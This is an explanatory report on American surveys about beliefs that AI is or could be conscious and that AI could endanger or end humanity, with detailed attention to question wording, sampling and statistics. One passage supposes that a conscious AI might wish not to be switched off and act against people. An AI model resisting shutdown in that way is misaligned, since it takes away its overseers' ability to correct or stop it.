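# Beliefs about AI consciousness and AI danger: who holds them and why they differ

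## The two beliefs and how surveys measure them

Opinion surveys on artificial intelligence include questions about two beliefs. One is that an AI system is or could become conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own. The other is that AI could gravely harm humanity or end it. Researchers and polling organisations have asked about both beliefs among the public, mostly in the United States, and among AI researchers. The results are hard to compare without knowing what each question meant, because survey writers define consciousness in different ways and danger in even more ways.

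Both ideas are older than today's AI, but two events brought them into ordinary news coverage. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA, a program trained on large amounts of text to hold a conversation, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Scientists and philosophers generally did not agree with him, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) recall in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that some critics thought the claim premature, while others complained that it distracted people from more pressing AI risks. That complaint implies that the two beliefs compete for attention, but one person can hold both.

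On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it. Later that year Jamie Elsey and David Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, surveyed Americans about the statement.

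### Consciousness, subjective experience and sentience

Philosophers often explain consciousness with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, meaning that it has an inner point of view. A thermostat registers a room's temperature, but hardly anyone thinks it feels warm. Consciousness in this sense is also called subjective experience. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one having them, such as happiness and suffering. A system that experienced colours but could not enjoy or mind anything would be conscious but not sentient.

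Surveys differ in which of these they measure. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) with American adults in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its questions are about sentience, explained in terms of happiness and suffering. Dreksler and colleagues, who surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024, asked about subjective experience, which they defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". Their examples include seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so a system that only saw and heard would have subjective experience by their definition but would not be sentient as AIMS explains the term. Respondents could see the definition again by pointing at any later mention of the term.

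At the start of the survey, before giving their definition, Dreksler and colleagues showed each respondent one of three words (consciousness, sentience or agency) and a list of eight mental capacities, and asked which capacities the word requires. Of the members of the public who got "consciousness", 88% ticked self-awareness and 61% emotions, but only 51% ticked subjective experience, which is what most philosophers mean by the word. For "sentience", 49% ticked subjective experience. The figures for AI researchers were only slightly higher, at 53% for "consciousness" and 55% for "sentience". Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people may have their own idea of these words, that the short description of subjective experience may have been unclear, or that respondents may not have read carefully. Whichever is right, a poll that asks whether AI is "conscious" without defining the word will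 collect many answers about self-awareness or emotion.

Timing also causes confusion. Whether any AI system is conscious today, whether any ever could be, and when the first might arrive are separate questions, and a person can consistently answer no, yes and "not for fifty years". In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, but 39% accepted or leaned towards the possibility that future systems would be, while 27% leaned the other way. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers who checked AI designs against six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no bar to future ones. A minority of philosophers think that some AI agents may already qualify under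 one of those theories, global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the many specialised parts of a mind.

Some questionnaires ask about present and future AI in a single question. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked practitioners and the public whether AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. A "no" is clear enough, but a "yes" might come from someone who thinks a chatbot is conscious now or from someone who expects a conscious machine in the next century.

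Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their sample for the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, would exist in 2034 and would exist in 2100. They gave the other half probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the year by which each would be reached. Respondents in the second group had to name a year even if they thought AI subjective experience was impossible, so a separate question asked everyone for the chance that no AI system will ever have it. The public's median answers were 5% for 2024 and 60% for 2100. Whether such answers count as belief in AI consciousness depends on the year and on how much probability one requires for a belief.

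*AI and Consciousness* (2026) compares a study published in 2024, in which most Americans granted language models some possibility of consciousness, with the 2023 AIMS finding that about a fifth thought sentient AI already existed. Both can be true of the same population, because people who allow a small chance of something will often answer no when the only choices are yes, no and not sure.

### Extinction, lesser harm and concern

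Extinction risk is the possibility that AI wipes out humanity. Most of what people fear from AI is less severe, such as lost jobs, fraud, surveillance, false information, and weapons in the wrong hands. A person can worry about losing jobs to AI without worrying about extinction. The September 2026 poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried that it may take jobs.

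It also matters whether people or AI itself would do the harm. In the announcement of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The first worry leads to policies that restrict access to a dangerous tool, and the second to policies for keeping control of a system that pursues its own goals. AIMS has a broader measure of perceived threat, which records how harmful respondents think AI may be to themselves, people in the United States and future people. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that respondents expect extinction.

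Being concerned about an outcome is also different from thinking it likely. Householders insure against fire although they do not expect one, and a 5% chance of human extinction would be reason enough for alarm. Someone else may think disaster probable but report little concern because it seems far off or impossible to prevent. So Quinnipiac's September 2026 finding that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival does not mean that 73% expect humanity to die out. Concern is a poor guide to what people predict, though it is arguably a better guide than their predictions to what they want done.

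### Four positions

Put the two beliefs together and there are four places to stand.

Some people think AI is or will be conscious and also dangerous. They might reason that a system with feelings will have desires, perhaps including a wish not to be switched off, and may act against us to satisfy them. In the May 2024 survey, most of the American public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it.

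Others expect AI to be conscious but not very dangerous. They may think that a being that can suffer is better able to care about the suffering of others, or they may see conscious AI as something like an animal, with feelings that matter and little power to hurt us. Their main worry may be how people treat AI.

People can also fear AI while denying that it feels anything. A chess program defeats its opponent without wanting to win, and on this view a much more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal and do great damage without being conscious. Someone who mainly fears human misuse of AI can also believe that it feels nothing.

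The last group holds neither belief. They may think that experience needs a living body or a soul, and that a machine does what its owners tell it to. One respondent to the 2026 AIMS survey wrote, "AI tools are non-living tools that don't have the capacity to experience feelings." Someone with the chess-program view could have written the same sentence, so a survey needs questions about both beliefs to tell which group a person belongs to.

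Which of the four groups a person falls into depends on the survey question. The median respondent in May 2024 gave a 5% chance that AI is conscious now and a 60% chance that it will be by the end of the century, which makes them a sceptic about present AI but closer to a believer about AI in 2100. Someone who worries about extinction but thinks it improbable counts as concerned about AI danger if the pollster asks how worried they are, but not if the pollster asks how likely it is.

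### Reading the figures

A nationally representative sample matches the whole adult population on traits such as age, sex and education. Ideally, every adult would have an equal chance of being selected. That is too expensive in practice, so pollsters recruit to quotas and then correct any remaining mismatch by weighting, or counting some answers more than others. Suppose women are 51% of adults but only 40% of respondents. Each woman's answer then counts as 51/40, or about 1.28 answers, and each man's as 49/60, or about 0.82.

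A survey sample can match the population on a few traits and still differ from it in opinions. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the nationally representative AIMS sample from 2024 with a sample from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its attitudes to AI differed substantially from those of the AIMS sample. The May 2024 survey may have a similar problem, because its public sample also came from Prolific. That sample was balanced on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation, but just over half of it had a university degree, well above the share among American adults.

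The margin of error is the range within which a figure might differ from the truth merely because the pollster spoke to some people and not to everyone. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, give the usual formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) puts the share of Americans who think some current AI is sentient at 17%, compared with 18% in 2021. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

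Margins of error grow as groups shrink. The May 2024 public sample included 93 people over 65, and a figure for them alone could be off by 10 points. The margin also doesn't cover errors from bad wording or from people who never reply. Of the 9,407 AI researchers invited to that survey, 6.2% ended up in the sample, and no calculation can show what the rest would have said.

A correlation measures how closely two things go together across people. It runs from −1 (more of one always goes with less of the other) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (more of one always goes with more of the other). Suppose 20% of people think AI is conscious and 50% think it is dangerous. If the beliefs are unrelated, 10% will hold both, because half of those who think AI is conscious will also think it is dangerous. If a survey finds that 15% hold both, the correlation is 0.25. The beliefs are then linked,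 but only loosely. A quarter of those who think AI is conscious see no danger, and most of those who see danger don't think AI is conscious.

Correlations can mislead when traits overlap. Older people may worry more about AI, but they may also use it less, and people who use it less may worry more. A regression estimates the difference in an answer that goes with each trait when the other measured traits are held equal. This estimate is called a regression coefficient.

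In a hypothetical survey that scores worry about AI from 0 to 100, young people average 40 if they use AI and 50 if they don't, while older people average 50 and 60. Older people score 10 points higher than young people with the same AI use, so the coefficient for age is 10. If 80% of the young but only 20% of the old use AI, the young average 42 overall and the old 58, a gap of 16 points. Ten of those points go with age and the other six with the difference in use. If the survey hadn't asked about AI use, the coefficient for age would have been 16. A coefficient is therefore not proof of a cause, because it is adjusted only for what the survey measured. Coefficients also have margins of error, and if the range around one includes zero, the survey doesn't show whether the trait makes any difference.

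## How many people hold each belief, and how wording changes the figures

The AIMS survey, which began a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, finds that roughly one American adult in six thinks an existing AI system is sentient, a share that has barely changed since 2021. Over the same five years, the share who think AI may harm future generations rose from 69% to 82%. Polls on whether AI could destroy humanity are more numerous and harder to reconcile. Two polls by different pollsters, taken within eight months of each other, found that 53% and 27% of Americans thought it likely.

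### Five waves of AIMS

The Sentience Institute put its 86 questions to 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, 1,169 between April and June 2023, 1,099 in November and December 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Each wave had a new sample, so researchers can use the series to measure changes in national opinion but not in individuals' views.

For the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* in 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), the polling company Ipsos recruited people to quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the census. Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few heavily weighted people can swing a result. The 1,232 respondents gave estimates only as precise as those from 942 equally weighted people, so the margin of error is about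 3 percentage points for a share near 50%.

The researchers told respondents that "robots/AIs" are intelligent things built by humans, with or without a body, and gave as examples robots, programs that solve problems and "virtual copies of human brains". They then asked whether any robots/AIs that exist today are sentient, with yes, no and not sure as the possible answers. The share who said yes was 18% in 2021, 20% in 2023, 17% in late 2024 and 17% in November 2026. These differences are all small enough to be chance. The share stayed about the same even though, over this period, Lemoine made his claim about LaMDA and chatbots went from a curiosity to an everyday tool.

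In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% of people thought sentient AI already existed, 45% said it did not and 38% were not sure, so fewer than half denied it. Asked whether robots/AIs could ever be sentient, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. The share saying yes had also been 35% in 2021, slightly below the figure of about 39% that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave when the Sentience Institute asked them to guess the result.

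Much of this uncertainty disappears from the results when people have to give a number. In 2021 Pauketat and colleagues also asked how many years it would be until AIs are sentient. Among those who didn't think it would never happen, most said it would happen within 20 years. When a question asks for a number and has no "not sure" option, people who would have chosen that option guess instead, and their guesses look like forecasts.

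These estimates are also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports a median of 10 years in 2021 and 5 years in 2023, but the drop could be due to chance or to a change in the instructions. In 2021 people typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "it has already happened", and in 2023 the codes were reversed. Some people in 2021 may have typed 0 to mean "already", as in zero years from now. The median excludes "never" answers, so these mistakes would have removed very short estimates and made the 2021 figure too high.

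It isn't obvious which machines the 17% have in mind. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 20% thought some AI was already sentient, but 10% thought ChatGPT was. The general question covers any AI a person can imagine, including humanoid robots and systems in secret laboratories, so someone can answer yes without believing that the chatbot on their phone is sentient.

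Another AIMS measure of the same belief has been just as flat. Respondents rate how far current AIs have certain capacities, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). In 2021 the averages were 63 for thinking analytically and 51 for being rational, but only 34 each for having feelings and experiencing emotions, according to Pauketat and colleagues. The ratings for feelings and emotions rose in 2023 but were back at their 2021 level by November 2026. Still, 34 is well above zero, and many people who wouldn't call an AI sentient attribute some feelings to it when they can answer on a scale.

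### What the threat questions ask

Perceived threat from AI has risen. AIMS measures it by having respondents rate, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether robots/AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the USA, and to future generations. In 2021, 64% agreed that robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA, and 69% agreed that they may be harmful to future generations. Respondents were less inclined to see a threat to themselves.

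By spring 2023 the threat score had risen, while most other opinions had stayed the same. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and scores between the two waves and found significant changes in nine. With that many comparisons, the usual 5% test would produce four or five false positives even if nobody had changed their mind, so the researchers applied a stricter test, and the rise in perceived threat was still significant.

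The news site 404 Media misreported what the latest figure measures. In *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, Gault (2026) writes that more than 82% of respondents in the 2026 wave believed sentient machines will be harmful to humans, up from 69% in 2021. The 2021 figure matches the AIMS item "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", which doesn't mention sentience and uses "may" rather than "will".

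Both changes can affect who agrees. Someone who expects AI to put their grandchildren out of work, but thinks sentient machines are nonsense, can agree with the AIMS statement and would reject Gault's. "May be harmful" is also a low bar, since almost any technology may harm someone in future generations.

The same article misstates which AIs other items were about. It says 85% want sentient AI to be subservient, but that statement was about robots/AIs in general. It says 63% agree that AI deserves respect, but that statement was about sentient robots/AIs. It also treats artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that can do most of what people can, as another name for sentient machines. A reader would conclude that Americans fear AI because they expect it to have feelings, which the threat items can neither confirm nor rule out.

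In Gault's favor, the threat statements appeared in a questionnaire with a definition of sentience and many questions about sentient AI, so respondents may have had sentient machines in mind even where the wording didn't mention them. The researchers recognized this problem, and in a supplementary 2023 survey they removed the word "sentient" from several of their usual items to compare the answers with and without it, but they left the comparison for later work.

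The rise is harder to dismiss, since the statements have stayed the same throughout and thirteen points is several times the margin of error. People may now picture something different when they read "robots/AIs". In 2021 they probably pictured a film robot or a robot vacuum, and by 2026 a chatbot their employer wanted them to use. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, told Gault that "AI is no longer just science fiction for people". If so, the trend reflects both growing fear and a change in what people fear, and the AIMS data can't show how much each contributed.

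### Polls on the end of humanity

None of the AIMS threat items mentions extinction, so the main evidence on that belief comes from commercial and media polls, whose questions differ greatly.

Some pollsters ask how likely AI is to destroy humanity. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults this question for Yahoo News, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% of them also thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. So at least one in ten thought humans were likely to lose control of AI but did not think AI was likely to destroy humanity.

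In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is about half the figure in the Yahoo poll, which had a smaller sample and was taken when AI was less capable and fewer people used it. Sampling error is about 2 points in each poll, and registered voters hardly differ enough from all adults to account for a gap of 26 points. The wording probably explains more of the gap, because people can think of humanity as destroyed even if some survive the collapse of civilisation, whereas extinction leaves no survivors.

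Jain also reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and that 25% both thought AI extinction likely and left AI off their list. The title equates leaving AI off the list with not caring, but a voter limited to two choices may put the cost of living and health care first and still care about AI, particularly if they think no politician will do anything about it. The poll does show that voters who think AI extinction likely rarely treat AI as a leading political issue, since only about 2% of all voters did both.

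The September 2026 polls came out when insiders' warnings about AI were all over the news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. From 13 to 15 September the research company Public First polled over 2,000 adults online for the news organisation Politico, and asked about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the fullest split of the answers: 17% thought it almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one, 7% none, and 15% could not answer.

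One question therefore supplied several headline numbers. Sputnik led with the 78% who saw any risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined the "almost certain" and "large or moderate" answers and left out the small risks. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, rounded the same figure up to about two thirds. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the answers don't support "fear" or "terrified", because Public First asked respondents to estimate a risk, not to say how they felt about it. The answers are also vague, since a "moderate" chance might mean one in two to one person and one in fifty to another, and the poll counts them together.

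Other pollsters ask about concern. YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023 how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 43% were very or somewhat concerned, 47% were not very or not at all concerned, and 11% were unsure. In the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September 2026, the share who were very or somewhat concerned was 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat).

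Some of this 30-point difference may be a real rise over three years, but the change is smaller when YouGov's own repeated question is compared over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, almost unchanged from 45%. Even among liberals, concern is 12 points below Quinnipiac's figure for the whole population.

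Quinnipiac's wording is milder than YouGov's. Quinnipiac asked about concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. It takes much less to be concerned about Quinnipiac's scenario, because a real threat may never be carried out and "could potentially" hedges it twice. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, compared with 11% of YouGov's, so some people who would have told YouGov they were unsure may have told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned". Neither figure measures how many people expect extinction, since someone can be very concerned about an outcome they think has a one-in-a-million chance.

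Fear of rogue AI can also look like a majority or a minority view depending on whether a poll asks people to rate one worry or choose between two. In the poll that CBS News published on 18 September 2026, most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac made respondents choose which concerned them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to do harm, while 33% picked autonomous AI agents. Someone could easily be in both the CBS majority and Quinnipiac's 52% by worrying about both dangers but more about human misuse.

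It is unclear how much of September's alarm was due to the news. Eleven months before Coxon resigned, the Yahoo poll had already found that a majority thought destruction likely. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%) was also about the same as in its March 2026 poll, so opinion of AI had not worsened generally. But Public First started its fieldwork five days after the resignation, and Politico reported no earlier answers to the same question to compare with the 63%.

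### Agreeing, choosing and answering unprompted

The widest gap between figures on AI extinction comes from a difference in question format. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on a supplement to AIMS, run from May to July 2023, that asked 1,099 American adults whether they agreed with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Of those with an opinion, 48% agreed. About 9% of British adults named AI when asked an open-ended question about likely causes of extinction.

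Differences between Britain and the United States may explain a few percentage points of the gap. The rest comes from how much the question prompts the respondent. An agree/disagree item supplies the idea and the wording, and mildly encourages agreement. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, particularly if they have never thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and the AIMS team raises it as a possible reason for some of their own results. An open question gives no prompt, so it finds the people who think of AI straight away and misses those who would agree only once it was mentioned.

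The 48% figure is probably too high as an estimate of settled belief, partly because it includes people who only somewhat agreed, and the 9% figure is too low.

The 2023 supplement reduced the effect of acquiescence by including a statement that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The researchers reversed its score before averaging it into an index of perceived risk, so the answers of someone who agrees with everything partly cancel out. The three threat statements in the main AIMS survey all point the same way, so acquiescence may have inflated the 82% recorded in 2026. The trend since 2021 is less affected, since people who agree with everything were presumably about as common then.

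A list falls between an open question and a ready-made statement. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. A list reminds people of each possibility, but the limit of three makes them choose. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity, but that three other causes are slightly more likely, isn't counted for AI at all. Lists like this can therefore show how AI ranks among the dangers, but not how many people believe in the danger from AI.

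Results can differ even when the wording is identical. The 2023 supplement repeated, word for word, a question about concern over extinction that YouGov had asked that April, and the level of concern was slightly higher. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement during the supplement's fieldwork, the panel was different, and respondents were in the middle of a long questionnaire about the risks of AI. Any of these could have added a few points.

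### Leaving out people with no opinion

AIMS calculates its percentages for threat and sentience differently. For agree/disagree statements, such as those on threat, it excludes people who chose "no opinion", so the 82% is a share of those who gave an opinion. For the yes/no questions on sentience, it includes people who answered "not sure" in the total, so the 17% is a share of all respondents.

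This is easy to correct roughly. In 2021 an average of 11% of respondents chose "no opinion" on the threat items. If that held for the item on future generations, the 69% who agreed were 69% of the remaining 89%, or about 62% of all adults. Going the other way, the 17% who thought in 2024 that sentient AI exists were 27% of those who said yes or no, because 17 ÷ (17 + 45) is 0.27. The same sum for other questions gives these results:

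| Belief | Survey and fieldwork | Share of everyone | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some current AI is sentient | AIMS, November to December 2024 | 17% | 27% |
| Sentient AI could be possible | AIMS, November to December 2024 | 35% | 58% |
| AI may harm future generations | AIMS, November to December 2021 | about 62% | 69% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, November 2023 | 43% | 48% |
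| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% | 74% |

Dropping the undecided adds 5 to 11 points to the figures on danger. It adds 10 points to the share who think AI is sentient now and 23 to the share who think it could be, because many more people are unsure about sentience. Whether to drop them depends on what people mean by "not sure". If they mean they haven't thought about it, leaving them out gives a fair picture of existing opinions. If they mean nobody knows, leaving them out removes the most common careful answer, arguably the one most philosophers of mind would give.

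The AIMS researchers take a third approach when they build their scores. They place "no opinion" at the midpoint of the seven-point scale, treating it as a neutral answer, because people without an opinion may differ systematically from other people, in which case removing them would bias the results. As a result, the score does not distinguish people who have weighed the question and come out in the middle from people who have no idea. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, avoids this problem by publishing the full distribution of answers, including "don't know" and "not sure", so readers can calculate percentages with or without those answers.

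### Naming a cause

YouGov's polls also suggest that people worry slightly more about the end of humanity when the question names a cause. In a 2026 poll, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology", left unspecified, would cause the end of the human race. In November 2023, when the question named AI, the figure was 43%.

The difference is tiny, but the general question should have produced the higher figure, because AI is a technology and anyone concerned that AI will end humanity ought to be at least as concerned that some technology will. The general question was also asked later, and YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen during 2025. By September 2026 the gap looks larger. Concern about "a technology" was 46% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans, while concern about AI was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. These aren't quite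 the same groups, and the alarming news of September may have raised the AI figures. A proper test would randomly assign the two wordings to halves of one sample on the same day.

An earlier YouGov poll, from 2023, had a similar pattern. About 70% of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, but only 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within the next thousand years. Part of the gap is there because people often worry about things they think are unlikely. Another part is probably there because "nuclear weapons" is easier to picture than "the next millennium".

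People report more worry about AI when a poll question names only AI than when AI is a possible answer that the question doesn't mention. Almost all the polls with striking headlines name AI.

### Who answers

Who is sampled can matter as much as how the question is worded. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questionnaire over the same months to their usual panel of 1,099 adults and to 1,510 adults from Prolific, where they had paid for the site's "Representative Sample" option. On the panel, 17% thought sentient AI already existed and 45% said it did not, compared with 11% and 64% on Prolific. The 6-point difference in the share who thought it existed has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questionnaire's items.

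Prolific users differed from the panel in several ways that its quotas don't cover. Just over half had a university degree, compared with 39% of the panel, and only 6% had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 47%. They were more liberal, and 36% had no religion, compared with 22%. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). These differences might explain the difference in opinions, in which case weighting could correct for them.

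Pauketat and colleagues found that perceived threat averaged 4.72 out of 7 in the panel and 4.47 in the Prolific sample, a gap of 0.25. They split this gap into two parts, using a method that economists apply to pay gaps between men and women. The first part is the gap predicted by the samples' differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI. The second is the part those differences don't explain.

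Based on their measured traits, Prolific users should have scored about 0.10 higher than the panel on threat. They scored 0.25 lower, so those traits explained −40% of the gap and left 0.35 unexplained. How often people used AI or read about it explained some of the gap, but their experiences, such as conversations with an AI, contributed a larger amount in the opposite direction. Moral concern about AI was also lower on Prolific, and measured traits explained about 4% of that gap.

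So a researcher who used Prolific and weighted the results to match the US population would still get the wrong answer, and wouldn't know it. Prolific participants differ from other Americans in some way the questionnaire didn't measure. The difference may come from who signs up for academic studies, or from how people who take many of them have learned to read the questions. The panel doesn't represent the country perfectly either, since its members also volunteer for surveys, but it is much closer to the census on education and income.

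The May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues recruited its public sample through Prolific, which may have affected its results. In AIMS, Prolific users were less likely than the panel to think sentient AI exists but more likely to think it possible (41% to 35%). The median answers in the May 2024 survey were similarly low for the present and higher for the future. A sample closer to the census might have given sentient AI a higher chance of existing in 2024 and a lower chance of existing by 2100. It might also have expressed more fear, since Prolific users in AIMS saw less threat from AI.

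## Age

Younger American adults attribute somewhat more mental life to AI than older ones do, and in 2023 they were twice as likely to be concerned that AI would end the human race. In a 2018 survey, however, older people were less supportive of developing AI and considered at least one of the problems it might cause more important than younger people did.

### Attributing a mind to AI

Pauketat and colleagues call age a "consistent" predictor of moral consideration for AI in their summary of the 2021 AIMS wave. In the 2023 supplement on AI safety, they list age among five traits that each predicted at least five of the survey's eight scores. They don't report in either summary whether older or younger people scored higher.

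The 2024 comparison between the AIMS panel and the Prolific sample gives indirect evidence about age. Prolific users were slightly younger, with 32% under 35 compared with 28% of the panel. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of each gap between the samples was associated with particular traits. The age difference alone predicted higher scores on Prolific for perceived threat and for mind perception, the average of the 0-to-100 ratings of AI's capacities. Since Prolific users were younger, this means that younger people scored higher on both.

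Age accounted for about 0.26 points of the difference in mind perception between the samples, and the published age bands suggest that their average ages were one to two years apart. A rough extrapolation suggests that a 70-year-old would score 5 to 10 points lower on mind perception than a 30-year-old with the same income, politics and experience of AI, and a quarter to half a point lower on the seven-point scale for perceived threat. Both differences are well under half of the typical spread between individuals. The estimates rest on a very small difference in age, and Pauketat and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so the sizes are guesses and even the direction is provisional.

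*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) found that older people scored higher on a related set of beliefs. It pooled the 2,401 respondents of the 2021 and 2023 waves, who imagined a future in which sentient AI is widespread and rated six statements about it from 1 to 5. Older people gave higher ratings to four of them: that people would exploit AIs for their labour, that scientists would use them as research subjects, that their welfare would be an important social issue, and that advocacy for their rights would be necessary. They also gave higher ratings to the other two, on cruel treatment and the importance of reducing the number of unhappy AIs, but those differences could be due to chance. Even the largest age effects were small, and would put a 70-year-old's rating about a quarter of a point above a 30-year-old's.

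The age group that sees less mind in AI expects more exploitation of it, but the regression held mind perception equal, so this finding applies to older and younger people who attribute the same capacities to AI. Without that adjustment, the difference might shrink or reverse, because people who see less mind in AI also tend to rate all six statements lower.

Neither analysis measures who says yes when asked whether an existing AI is sentient.

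### Danger

Age groups differ most about extinction. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023, 60% of those under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. If each group made up about a fifth of the sample, the gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

Leading questions don't seem to explain the age gap in concern about AI. YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI and extinction after a question about pausing AI research that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and readers objected that this primed people to worry. A 1,000-person poll later the same month put the pause question further down and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. Older people were less concerned in both polls.

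Another poll, taken in May 2023, found that people aged 50 to 64 were the most likely to call AI a danger to humanity, though the question wasn't about extinction. An analysis that assumes age has a straight-line effect, as *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* does, would miss a peak in late middle age.

The earliest detailed evidence comes from Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018 and reported the results in 2019 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report, reports that 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Before rating their support or opposition, each respondent read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis.

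Zhang and Dafoe ran a regression with all their demographic variables at once, including sex, race, education, income, party, religion and programming experience. They also asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and about how important it is to manage 13 specific problems. The age coefficients, from the appendix *Additional data analysis results*, compare each older group with adults under 38:

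| Age in 2018 | Support for developing AI | Support for developing high-level machine intelligence | Importance of managing hiring bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 53 | −0.16 (± 0.12) | −0.12 (± 0.12) | +0.11 (± 0.14) |
| 54 to 72 | −0.18 (± 0.12) | −0.03 (± 0.12) | +0.35 (± 0.12) |
| 73 and older | −0.16 (± 0.20) | +0.12 (± 0.20) | +0.44 (± 0.14) |

The two columns on support are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. A coefficient of −0.16 is a small difference. It would put the typical person in the older group at about the 44th percentile of the younger one. Programming experience was associated with a difference of 0.30 in the other direction. The estimate for the oldest group is as large as the others, but that group was smaller, so the margin of error is wider and the true difference could be zero.

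The column on hiring bias is in points, on a question where answers averaged about 2.5. Its age coefficients apply only to bias in hiring software, because that was the baseline issue in a regression that lets the effect of age vary by issue. The appendix, however, presents them as predicting the importance of AI governance issues in general. Age might make more or less difference to how people rate autonomous weapons or AI systems that fail to share human values.

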